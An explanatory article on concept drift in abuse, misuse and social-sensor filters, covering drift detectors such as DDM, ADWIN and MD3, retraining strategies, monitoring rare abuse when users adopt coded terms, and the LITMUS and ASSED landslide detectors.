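# Concept drift in abuse and misuse filters: can drift detection and retraining keep up with users who change their words?

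## What does it mean for a filter to go out of date?

Online platforms and AI companies use automatic filters to find harmful text among far more items than people could read. An abuse filter flags posts that break a platform's rules, such as hate speech or spam. A misuse filter flags requests to an AI model, or answers from it, that would help someone do harm. Both are classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, and both learn their sorting rule from labeled examples collected in the past. People keep inventing words and giving old words new meanings, but the rule doesn't change after training, so the filter makes more mistakes over time. Machine-learning researchers call the underlying change concept drift.

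The problem also arises outside abuse filtering. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a system that finds landslides by collecting social media posts with words such as "landslide" and "mudslide". Most of the posts it collected were unrelated to actual landslides. Musaev, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a Real-time Service for Landslide Detection*, list some frequent irrelevant topics, including a football player's worst rating of the year "by a landslide", lyrics from the Fleetwood Mac song "Landslide", and a dessert named after the mudslide cocktail. A classifier has to separate these from posts about disasters, and the mix of posts changes over the year.

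### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A text classifier works on numbers, so software first converts each post into a list of numbers. The list may record how often each word appears in the post, or it may be a vector (a point in a space of many dimensions) that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Training adjusts the classifier until posts labelled harmful tend to get high scores and other posts low ones.

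OpenAI's free moderation service shows what a filter's output can look like. Its guide, *Moderation*, describes a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including hate, harassment and advice on committing illicit acts, with a yes-or-no flag beside each score. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scored 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flagged only the violence category.

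A filter turns scores into decisions by flagging everything that scores at or above a threshold. *FlexGuard* (2026), which describes a moderation model with scores from 0 to 100, sets the threshold at 20 for a strict platform, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 20 reduces the false negative rate, the share of harmful items that the filter misses, but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. Changing the threshold of a given classifier cannot improve both rates.

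The right balance between missing abuse and flagging harmless posts depends on how much harm each error does. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) treats missed hate speech as the worse error, so it limits misses to 5% of hateful posts and wrongful flags to 10% of harmless ones. It uses two thresholds, sends posts that score between them to human reviewers, and picks the pair that meets both limits with the least human review.

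Small changes in these rates matter because harmless items usually far outnumber harmful ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that catches 90% of bad messages with a false positive rate of 1%, which sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. At 1.5%, the number is 750. Suppose a platform gets 100,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. A filter with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 of the abusive posts but also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong even though both error rates seem acceptable.

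People set a filter's threshold using past data. *ConformalGuard* proposes a way to choose one with a statistical guarantee on the false positive rate, but the guarantee assumes that future items come from the same source as the items used to choose the threshold. When they don't, the error rates change even though the threshold stays the same.

### What people write, and what it means

Write X for the text of a post and Y for its right label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every pairing of the two: how likely it is that a post drawn at random from the stream has this text and deserves this label. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review of more than 130 publications, define concept drift as any change in that distribution from one time to the next. They then split it in two:

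P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes what people write, and P(Y | X) is the probability that a post with a given text deserves the label. Either factor can change without the other. Researchers call a change in P(X) alone virtual drift and a change in P(Y | X) real drift.

The word "landslide" gives an example of the first kind of drift. *Concept Drift Adaptive Physical Event Detection for Social Media Streams* (Suprem, Musaev and Pu, 2019) uses the example of election season in the United States, often October and November, when many more posts say that someone won by a landslide. Here Y is "about a disaster" or "not about a disaster", and the right label for "the senator won in a landslide" is the same in November as in June. Only the number of such posts has changed, so the drift is in P(X).

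Virtual drift can make a filter less accurate even though the correct rule for sorting posts has not changed. A perfect classifier would be unaffected, but real classifiers approximate the rule, and they do so best for the kinds of text that were common in training. Suprem and colleagues point out that a model fitted too closely to election posts can miss more real landslides in other months because it has learned to associate the word "landslide" with politics. Conversely, a filter trained in spring might flag victory speeches in November. A filter's error rate is also an average over whatever people are writing. If it wrongly flags election posts more often than song lyrics, its false positive rate will rise when elections come, even if no words change their meaning.

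Suppose that members of some forum start to use "thimble" as an insulting name for an ethnic minority. In this invented example, "thimble" is a coded term, a word or spelling whose meaning insiders know but a filter does not detect. Before the change, "thimbles everywhere you look these days" was a remark by someone who collects sewing things. Afterwards the same sentence may be abuse. The right label Y for the same text X is now different, so P(Y | X) has changed. At first P(X) may hardly change, since a few dozen people using an ordinary word have little effect on its frequency across millions of posts. If the insult catches on, "thimble" becomes more common, and P(X) and P(Y | X) change together, which Lu and colleagues describe as the usual situation in many real applications.

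A program can detect a change in P(X) from the posts alone, by counting. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that detecting a change in P(Y | X) typically requires fresh labels. For "thimble", someone who knows the word's current meaning has to label recent posts.

Whether drift counts as a change in P(X) or in P(Y | X) depends on how much of the situation X includes. Suppose a crude filter checks only whether a post contains "landslide", and 30 in 100 such posts concern disasters in August but only 5 in 100 in November. For this filter, P(Y | X) has fallen from 0.30 to 0.05, although it has not changed for a filter that takes in the whole sentence. Similarly, if X included the forum where a post appeared and what its author had written before, "thimble" as a coded insult and "thimble" as a sewing term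 might no longer be the same X. More context turns some real drift into virtual drift, but the filter still needs examples of the new use.

Documented cases closely resemble the invented one. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that certain French online communities use "Suédois" (Swedes) as a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. When the language model GPT-4o-mini was asked to explain a post saying that something was no dearer than "teachers and Swedes", it described a comparison of prices. The paper adds that a human annotator who did not know the code would probably have made the same mistake. In Chinese, "Android" has become a label for people the speaker considers poor or lacking in taste, in contrast to iPhone owners.

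That last example comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, who collected 974 such terms and tested how well existing tools handle them. Perspective, Google's widely used service for scoring toxic comments, flagged 5.9% of 490 harmful sentences built on these words, and Baidu's moderation service flagged none. Novelty explains only part of the failure, because Perspective was already weak in Chinese and was right only 74% of the time on ordinary sentences without new words. On the other hand, the test left out the newest terms, such as a code that a small group adopted last week, because Cui and colleagues kept only words whose harmful meaning already appeared in the top results of a Google search. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model, flagged 91.8% of the same sentences, so some software could recognize the meanings.

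### Wrong with full confidence

A filter often gives an unfamiliar use a confident score instead of a middling one that would send the post to a human. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) explains why with a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs. All the dogs in its training data are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Because colour separates the two classes perfectly, the classifier may learn to rely on colour alone. If it does, it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence. The paper calls such errors unknown unknowns, in contrast to known unknowns, where the classifier errs but its low confidence gives a warning.

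When users turn "thimble" into an insult, the filter can be confidently wrong about it. Years of posts about sewing have tied the word firmly to the harmless class, and the new insult contains no slur or threat to raise the score. Suppose the filter gives it 0.02. The score doesn't distinguish the insult from the sewing posts, so lowering the threshold to 0.02 would also flag every sewing post, along with a great deal of other harmless text.

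The numbers that a platform watches daily can even improve. On the invented platform above, suppose the users who write 300 of the 1,000 daily abusive posts switch to "thimble", and the filter misses all 300. It still catches 630 of the other 700, or 90%, but its overall false negative rate has risen from 10% to 37%. The false positive rate is unchanged, and the total number of flags has dropped from 1,890 to 1,620, which looks like a fall in abuse to anyone who counts flags.

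Developers know about this limitation. Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, warns that its models will be "unable to detect patterns of toxicity it has not seen before" and will wrongly flag comments that resemble earlier toxic ones. Published test results seldom help, because they also date from a particular moment. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), issued in June 2026, describes a moderation model released in September 2024. Its accuracy figures come from datasets that existed on the release date, so they don't measure how well the model handles words whose meaning changed in the twenty months between.

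### The pace of change and its cause

Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. In abrupt drift, a new state replaces the old one at once, as when a forum agrees on a new code word overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new states coexist for a time while the new one takes a growing share. "Thimble" more likely drifted this way, with collectors and abusers using the word side by side. Some writers use "incremental drift" for a single meaning that changes continuously, without a clear before and after. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as when talk of election landslides comes back in autumn and then fades.

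Recurring drift is the easiest kind to manage, because an old classifier, or old training data, may fit again when the old conditions return. It's debatable whether predictable recurrences should count as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses the word only for changes that nobody could foresee, and treats hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept. On that view, a landslide filter that fails every November is badly designed, because its designers didn't account for the time of year. New coded terms, however, can't be predicted from the date, and there is no older classifier to bring back for them.

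Language can change quickly. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which words on social media gained or lost meanings within weeks, and sometimes within hours or minutes. The review also gives a slower example, "awful", which was praise in the 1850s and had turned negative by the 1900s.

For a filter that polices people, the cause of a change matters at least as much as its speed. Intrinsic drift is drift that would have happened whatever the classifier did. Elections, for example, happen regardless of how a landslide detector sorts posts. Performative drift is drift that the classifier's own decisions cause. The name goes back to *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studied predictions that influence what they predict. This drift can happen without anyone intending it. In an example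 from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation system recommends the fastest road, and so many drivers take it that it stops being the fastest. On a platform, people whose posts keep disappearing might leave, and their way of writing would then disappear from the data.

Adversarial drift is performative drift produced by people trying to get past the classifier. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives three characteristics of it: only the harmful items change, the way they change depends on the classifier in use, and the aim is always to make that classifier fail.

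The two real coded terms fall on different sides of this distinction. Cui and colleagues trace the insulting use of "Android" to social stereotypes about phone owners, which could have spread on a platform with no filter. According to *ToxiFrench*, "Suédois" is used to bypass automated filters. The two look alike in the data, because in both cases a harmless word acquires a harmful use and P(Y | X) changes. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors, which monitor a data stream and signal when it changes, cannot tell performative drift from intrinsic drift.

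Methods for handling intrinsic drift are well developed. They detect the change, gather recent labels and retrain the classifier. Suprem and colleagues did this for landslides, using news reports and physical measurements as the source of labels. The election season does not change in response to a better classifier, but a group that chose "thimble" to escape a filter can choose another word the day after the filter catches up. Sethi and Kantardzic object that most methods for handling drift assume a benign change that an update will fix. Those methods are still obvious candidates for abuse and misuse filters, where much of the drift may be adversarial. Can they keep such a filter accurate when each update gives the people it monitors a reason to change their words again?

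## How do drift detectors and retraining schedules work?

A drift detector computes a statistic from recent posts, compares it with the same statistic from earlier posts, and raises an alarm when chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If people have labelled the posts, the statistic can be the classifier's error rate. Without labels, it has to come from the text or the classifier's scores. Two of the best-known detectors, DDM and ADWIN, usually track the error rate.

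### Counting mistakes with DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection*. DDM tracks a classifier's error rate, one labelled item at a time. While the data stay the same, a classifier that keeps learning should become more accurate, or at least no worse, so a clear rise in its error rate suggests that the data have changed.

Let p_i be the share of the first i items that the classifier got wrong. Even when nothing changes, p_i wobbles, with a standard deviation of

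s_i = √(p_i × (1 − p_i) / i)

The program stores the values of p and s from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, as p_min and s_min. After every new item it checks two thresholds:

- Warning level: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- Drift level: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

At the warning level, the program starts saving items. If the error rate falls back, it treats the warning as a false alarm. If the error rate reaches the drift level, the program trains a new classifier on the saved items alone and starts counting again from zero.

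Suppose a classifier has misclassified 10% of 10,000 posts, so s_min is 0.3 percentage points, and its error rate then suddenly doubles. On average, DDM will reach the warning level after about 310 more posts and the drift level after about 640, and it will train the new classifier on the roughly 330 posts in between. Because p_i averages over everything since the last reset, DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period. If the error rate had stayed at 10% for a million posts instead of 10,000, DDM would take about 6,000 posts to reach the drift level after the same doubling.

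Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets, most of which changed abruptly. On one of them, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On the dataset with gradual drift, the network's error rate fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, though a decision tree improved much more. They also used real electricity prices from Australia, where nobody knew when drift had happened. A decision tree trained on the stretch of data that DDM selected got 10.4% of the last day's price movements wrong, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. That matched the lowest error rate among 134 training sets that the researchers compared using the last day's actual price movements.

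Gradual drift is hard for DDM to detect because its running average of errors smooths out a slow rise. EDDM, a later variant designed for slow changes, tracks the number of items between one mistake and the next.

### Cutting the window with ADWIN

DDM keeps every item in its average until an alarm goes off. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proposed a detector that adjusts the length of its window, the stretch of recent data it examines. The person running it doesn't have to guess how fast the data will change.

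ADWIN's window holds a series of numbers, typically 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. When a new number arrives, the program considers ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ items and a newer part with n₁. It compares the average of the two parts, and if they differ by at least ε_cut, it drops the oldest items and tests again. While no cut passes the test, the window grows. The threshold is

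ε_cut = √( (1 / 2m) × ln(4 / δ′) )

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and δ′ = δ/n for a window of n items. The user chooses δ, which limits the probability of a false alarm. Dividing it by n makes up for testing many cuts, since one of them might show a large difference by luck.

With δ at 0.002 and a window of 2,000 posts split in half, the error rates of the two halves must differ by about 12 percentage points for ADWIN to detect a change. With 200,000 posts, a difference of 1.4 points is enough. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a version that accounts for variance, which lowers the threshold when mistakes are rare. Both versions need more posts to detect smaller changes.

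When they track errors, both detectors need someone to correctly label every item they count, and a week's delay in labelling delays the alarm by a week. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, worked out the cost of labelling for hate speech on Twitter, which then carried about 500 million posts a day. Labelling 0.5% of them at 50 posts per dollar would cost $50,000 a day and occupy 350 people. Suprem and Pu (2019), in *ASSED*, which describes a later version of the landslide detector, estimated that labelling even 0.01% would take 20 people working eight hours a day.

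### Comparing posts without labels

Detectors that need no labels often use a two-sample test. The test compares a reference sample, such as posts from the training period, with a recent sample, and calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both came from the same source. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests on collections of images.

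The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples using one number per item, such as the filter's score. For every possible value, it finds the share of each sample at or below that value, and it reports the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose the largest gap is 0.04, because 95% of last month's posts scored 0.2 or less but only 91% of this week's did. With 10,000 posts in each sample, a gap above about 0.019 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

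A filter usually represents each post as hundreds of numbers, called features. Testing 500 features separately at the 5% level would produce about 25 alarms even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each test must reach 0.01%. This controls false alarms but makes a change in a single feature harder to detect.

Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, handles all the numbers together. It adds the average similarity between pairs of posts within the old sample to the average within the new sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new posts. If the samples come from the same source, the result should be close to zero. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computing, and Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 new items for this test. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in online retail, reproduced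 their accuracy figures for this test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov version.

Another method is to train a second classifier to tell old posts from new ones. If it correctly sorts clearly more than half of a balanced set of unseen posts, the posts have changed. A person can then label the posts it most confidently calls new, which gives a rough idea of whether the change matters. For a filter, this could reveal a new coded term that a single distance score wouldn't show. In the image experiments, though, the most sensitive method was testing the outputs of the classifier already in use.

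Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far apart two distributions are. Let P be the old distribution of words or topics, Q the new one, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum, over all words, of P(word) × log₂(P(word) / M(word)). The distance is the square root of JSD, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no words in common. If 20% of "landslide" posts are about politics in August and 60% in October, JSD is about 0.125 and the distance about 0.35. That number needs a yardstick, because two samples from an unchanged stream are never quite identical. One option is to measure the distance between many pairs of ordinary weeks and raise an alarm when a new distance is well outside their range.

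All these methods track only P(X), what people write, so they can miss when a harmless word becomes an insult. They also raise alarms over harmless changes. In a small artificial example, Sethi and Kantardzic shifted the data by the same amount in two opposite directions. The Hellinger distance, a measure similar to Jensen-Shannon, was 0.58 both times. One shift moved items towards the classifier's boundary and raised its error rate by 5 percentage points, while the other moved them away and did no harm.

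### Watching the uncertain cases

Margin density is meant to filter out the harmless shifts. It is the share of items that fall in the margin, the region near the boundary where the classifier's predictions are least certain. For a classifier that gives probabilities, the margin might include every item whose probability of being harmful is between 0.25 and 0.75. For a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a line or its equivalent in more dimensions, the training procedure defines the margin. For classifiers that give only a yes or no, Sethi and Kantardzic train many of them on different subsets of the features and count the items on which their answers differ.

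Their detector, MD3, begins by measuring the usual margin density and accuracy, along with how much each varies, on labelled training data. It then processes unlabelled items one by one. If S is 1 for an item in the margin and 0 for any other, the running density is

MD_new = λ × MD_old + (1 − λ) × S

With λ = 0.998, for example, each new item has a weight of 1 in 500, and older items gradually lose influence. When the density moves too far above or below its usual value, typically by more than two standard deviations, people label the next batch. If accuracy on that batch has dropped significantly, the program retrains the classifier on it. Otherwise the program treats the change as a false alarm and leaves the classifier as it is.

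On a stream of 6,213 emails, a spam filter that was never retrained classified 57.5% correctly. Labelling every email and retraining the filter whenever its measured accuracy fell raised this to 90.6%. Two versions of the MD3 drift detector reached 87.3% and 89.2% with labels for 18.9% of the stream, in addition to the first 15%, which trained the original filter. A detector based on Hellinger distance used the same number of labels and reached 80.7%. On phishing websites, the Hellinger detector did slightly better than MD3, with 92.8% against 91.7% and 90.8%, but used four times as many labels.

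MD3 can miss a change that happens entirely outside the margin. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's artificial examples, all the features shifted at once and the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the margin density barely changed. They considered such drift rare in practice. But a filter that gives the new insult "thimble" a score of 0.02 is making an error outside the margin. A year later, Sethi and Kantardzic also warned that attackers could evade or mislead the detector.

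### How the detectors compare now

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare older drift detectors with newer ones. In one, Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted one change at a random point. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of drift, and ranked 14 detectors by a score that rewards finding changes and penalizes false alarms. SEED and STEPD, which both use labels, did best overall. STEPD compares the classifier's accuracy on recent items with its accuracy since the start of the stream.

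In the test most relevant to coded terms, some items abruptly received a different label while their features stayed the same. SEED had an average rank of 1.1, STEPD 2.4, ADWIN 7.1 and DDM 9.9. ABCD(X), which monitors the features and uses no labels, ranked close to last at 13.1. It ranked first on every dataset when the change abruptly rearranged the order of the features, but close to last again, at 12.7, when items with high values of one feature abruptly disappeared from the stream. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift. The benchmark also gave the label-based detectors the correct label immediately after each prediction, so it doesn't measure how well they work when moderators take a week to label items.

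*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten label-based detectors on 16 datasets and found no overall winner. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but raised more false alarms. DDM was slower and more conservative. A detector's behavior also depends on the classifier whose mistakes it counts. On one dataset with gradual drift, DDM raised a false alarm about once in 238,000 items when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, and about once in 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. Choosing a detector for an abuse filter from a published ranking would be unwise without testing it on that filter's own mistakes.

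### Retraining with or without an alarm

The simplest response to drift is to retrain the filter on a fixed schedule, such as every week, using whatever labels the platform has gathered. This needs no drift detector, and labelling costs are predictable. The filter is never more than a week behind the newest available labels, though that may be slow if abusers change their words in a day. Retraining only when a detector raises an alarm can be faster, and it avoids unnecessary retraining when little is changing. The delay is then the time until the alarm plus the time to collect enough new labels. If the detector tracks the filter's errors, the platform also has to pay for labels while nothing is changing.

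In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) compared the two approaches on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensor readings. They used random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. One forest learned only from the first batch of data. Two others retrained on a fixed schedule, one on the latest batch and one on all the data so far. On a stream called Rialto, the forest that never retrained got 14.2% right, while the two that did got 80.3% and 81.3%.

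An adaptive forest with built-in drift detectors ranked best overall when it could learn from each item immediately. Gower-Winter and colleagues then made it wait for batches of labels, as the scheduled forests had to. Under those conditions, one of the two scheduled forests was the most accurate on each of the 11 streams. The forest that kept all the data was best on eight, and the one that used only the latest batch was best on three, including two insect streams. Detectors helped a simpler classifier on some data. On the insect stream with abrupt changes, the ADWIN detector raised the classifier's accuracy from 53.6% to 63.2%, while resetting the classifier every 60 items gave only 54.2%.

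They also argue that nobody can usually check whether an alarm was right. Suppose a coded term's share of posts grows steadily from nothing to 10% over 100 days. A detector that compares the first 50 days with the last 50 finds averages of 2.5% and 7.5%, though the share started at zero and ended at 10%. Different windows would give different averages, so the drift that a detector reports depends partly on its windows. Detectors that raise more alarms often appear to work better, up to a point, perhaps because each alarm triggers retraining on newer data. This is a good reason to compare any detector with a fixed retraining schedule that uses the same number of labels. None of the 11 streams contained posts written to get past a filter, so the results don't show which approach is better for abuse.

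Either approach also requires choosing which old posts to keep for training. A sliding window of fixed length drops the oldest item when a new one arrives. Gama and colleagues note that a short window adapts quickly but makes the classifier less accurate in stable periods, while a long window is more accurate in stable periods but adapts slowly. The window needs a steady supply of new labels, and after an abrupt change, outdated examples stay in the training data until the window has moved past them. Bifet, Pfahringer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient data stream classification via probabilistic adaptive windows*, mix some older examples with the recent ones so that the classifier keeps part of what it learned before the change.

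An ensemble keeps several classifiers and combines their votes. Dynamic Weighted Majority lowers a classifier's voting weight when it makes a mistake, removes classifiers whose weight gets too low, and adds a new one when the ensemble gets an item wrong. *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift* (2022) also lists ensembles that store old classifiers and bring them back when earlier conditions return. When drift recurs, as in election seasons, this can save the time and labels needed to train a new classifier, though finding out which old one fits still takes some recent labels.

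Active learning reduces labelling costs by choosing which posts people should review. It usually picks the posts nearest the filter's decision boundary, because their labels are most likely to change the rule. The delay is then mainly the time people take to label them. But this method also misses a coded insult that the filter confidently scores at 0.02, so a platform should spend part of its labelling budget on randomly chosen posts. Self-training, in which the classifier learns from labels it has assigned itself, needs no new human labels but can repeat the classifier's mistakes.

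### When one post in a thousand is abusive

Most of the benchmarks above measure overall accuracy or test detectors that track it. For abuse filters, overall accuracy can hide the most important failure, which is missed abuse. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its filter catches 90% of the abusive posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). The filter misses 100 abusive posts and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, for a total of 10,090 mistakes and an error rate of 1.009%.

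Now suppose a new coded term spreads and recall falls to 60%. The filter misses 400 abusive posts instead of 100, but the number of wrongful flags stays the same, so the error rate rises only to 1.039%. A filter that flagged nothing would have an error rate of 0.1%.

A rise of 0.03 percentage points is noticeable only if it is large compared with the standard error, the typical random variation in a measured rate. If people label all million posts, the standard error is about 0.01 points, so the rise is three standard errors. If they label a random sample of 10,000 posts, which is already a lot of work, the standard error is 0.1 points. The rise is then less than a third of the standard error, too small to distinguish from random variation.

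Even with unlimited labels, detectors that track the overall error rate are very slow to detect failure on a rare class. If DDM has counted a million posts before the change, it will need on average about 700,000 more to reach the warning level and about eight million more to reach the drift level. ADWIN, in the version that allows for rare mistakes and with δ set to 0.002, needs roughly 11 million labelled posts on each side of the change.

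Label-free tests on the whole stream can also miss changes in a small number of abusive posts. If the wording changes in 300 abusive posts out of a million, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap can grow by at most 0.0003, but with two samples of a million posts each, the gap must reach about 0.0019 to trigger an alarm at the 5% level. Sethi and Kantardzic likewise warn that detectors that monitor the features are ineffective for changes in a small class.

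Tracking recall separately helps. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a detector by Wang and Abraham that follows the true positive rate (another name for recall) and the false positive rate as separate series. This makes even the random sample of 10,000 posts more useful. The sample contains about ten abusive posts, and a filter with 90% recall should catch nine of them. It would catch six or fewer out of ten only 1.3% of the time, so a count that low would suggest that recall had fallen. With 100 abusive posts, a fall from 90 caught to 60 would be unmistakable, but finding 100 by random sampling means labelling about 100,000 posts.

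Stratified sampling gets more information from the same labeling effort. The platform divides posts into groups, called strata, and labels more posts from the groups where a change would show, such as the flagged posts. Before the change, 900 of the 10,890 flagged posts were abusive, and afterwards 600 of 10,590 were.

| What the platform measures | Posts labelled | Before | After | Change, in standard errors |
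|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all posts | 1,000,000 | 1.009% | 1.039% | 3.0 |
| Error rate, random sample | 10,000 | 1.009% | 1.039% | 0.3 |
| Abusive share of flagged posts | 1,000 | 8.3% | 5.7% | 3.0 |

Labelling 1,000 flagged posts thus gives about as strong a signal as labelling all million posts and watching the error rate. The signal is ambiguous, though, because the share of flagged posts that are abusive would also fall if people posted less abuse. To tell evasion from a real fall in abuse, the platform has to look for missed abuse among the posts the filter let through.

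Searching unflagged posts at random is slow, since 2,000 of them would contain on average 0.2 abusive posts before the change and 0.8 after it. Suppose the 20,000 unflagged posts with the highest scores contain three quarters of the missed abuse. Labelling 2,000 of those would turn up about 7 or 8 abusive posts before the change and 30 after it. The platform can then estimate recall for the whole stream by weighting each stratum by its actual size. Sampling by score fails if the new term scores 0.02, so the platform also has to label some posts chosen for other reasons, such as user complaints or a sudden rise in the use of a word.

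## How did landslide detection from social media keep its classifier current?

A social sensor is a stream of social media posts that researchers use to detect events. In an early example, *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) detected earthquakes in Japan by treating every Twitter user as a noisy instrument that sometimes reports shaking. A program searched for tweets with words such as "earthquake" and "shaking", and a classifier removed the ones about things like an earthquake conference or a handshake. The classifier also had to remove tweets about yesterday's earthquake, which came too late for a warning.

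A strong earthquake produces so many tweets that the system can detect it even if the classifier gets some of them wrong. About 35% of the tweets that passed the classifier were false alarms, but if such errors are independent, the probability that five tweets are all wrong is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%. The system detected 96% of earthquakes that reached intensity 3 on the Japan Meteorological Agency's scale, and its emails went out much faster than the agency's broadcasts.

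Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used searches instead of posts to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors with flu symptoms. Its developers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points and kept the best matches. Some of those terms probably tracked winter more than flu, and the system missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season. Google revised the model that year and then changed it little until October 2013. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point more than double the official figure.

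Google Flu Trends probably failed partly because Google's search engine had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which changed what people typed even when the amount of flu stayed the same. Official figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than Google's live one, and combining the two sources worked better than using either alone. Suprem and Pu cite Google Flu Trends as the kind of failure they designed their landslide detector to avoid. The detector also combines a fast, unreliable source with slow, trusted ones, and uses the slow ones to retrain its classifiers.

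### The first landslide detector

The Georgia Tech detector is called LITMUS. *Landslide Detection Service Based on Composition of Physical and Social Information Services* (Musaev, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version with a fixed classifier. Every 30 minutes it searched Twitter, YouTube and Instagram for "landslide" and "mudslide". On Twitter, more of the posts it found were about the Fleetwood Mac song "Landslide" than about actual landslides.

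LITMUS removed irrelevant posts in stages. It first rejected posts with certain stop words, such as "election", or lines from popular songs. It then dropped posts that named no recognizable place and used a classifier to filter the rest. In December 2013, these stages reduced 45,391 tweets to 2,815. LITMUS then assigned the remaining posts to cells on a map, each about 4.6 kilometres across at the equator, and combined them with earthquake and rainfall data to score each cell.

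For that month, 71% of LITMUS's detections were right (its precision), and its recall was 82%. It found 25 of the 27 landslides that the US Geological Survey listed, plus 40 that weren't on the list. The two it missed affected very small areas.

This version could not update itself. A stop list containing the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" would not catch lyrics from a later song, and someone would have had to keep labelling posts to retrain the classifier. Landslide detection also leaves less room for error than earthquake detection. In the group's later data, more than half of the detected events had only one post, so misclassifying one post could produce a false detection or miss a real landslide.

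### How a rain gauge can label a tweet

ASSED, a system Suprem and Pu published in 2019, gets new labels without human labellers. It collects posts from Twitter and Facebook that contain "landslide", "mudslide" or "rockslide", or other grammatical forms of these words. These keywords stay the same from month to month, and only the steps after collection adapt.

ASSED next works out which place a post is about. Fewer than 0.5% of posts come with coordinates, so it looks for place names in the text. Standard software often misses these names in short posts, so ASSED stores each place name it finds in a post or an official record for a few days and searches other posts for the same string. If one person has reported a landslide in a town, other people may be writing about it too.

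Meanwhile, the program builds a list of real landslides from corroborating sources, which are slow, trusted records independent of the posts. The US Geological Survey had stopped publishing up-to-date landslide reports by then, so ASSED uses several substitutes:

- A news article that its publisher has tagged "landslide" or "mudslide" is enough by itself.
- An earthquake above magnitude 7 counts if rain fell in the area within three days.
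- An earthquake above magnitude 6 counts if there was also rain and an official forecast put the chance of a landslide above 30%.
- A forecast above 70% counts if there was rain within three days.

Only the news articles report actual landslides. The other rules list a landslide when conditions make one likely, so some listed events may never have happened.

ASSED then matches posts to events. It labels a post as being about a disaster if the post contains one of the keywords, refers to the same map cell as a recorded event, and was written within three days of that event. Suppose a newspaper reports a landslide in a hill town on the 12th of the month. A post from the 11th that names the town and mentions a mudslide becomes a positive training example without anyone reading it. A post about drinking a mudslide cocktail in the town that evening would be mislabeled the same way, but such cases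 should be rare.

The records can arrive late because ASSED needs them only for training. *EventMapper* (Suprem and Pu, 2020), which describes the system's successor, reports that news coverage of a landslide typically appears two to three days after the event. That delay would be too long for detection, but it hardly matters for a classifier trained at the end of each month on that month's posts.

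On average, fewer than 5% of posts match a recorded event. *Event Detection in Noisy Streaming Data* (Suprem and Pu, 2019) gives monthly figures for a later version of the system, and its counts of labelled posts are the same as those for July to December 2018 in the landslide papers. The share of posts that matched ranged from 0.74% in August to 12.49% in November. Over the six months, the program labelled 1,845 posts and left about 54,000 for the classifiers to judge.

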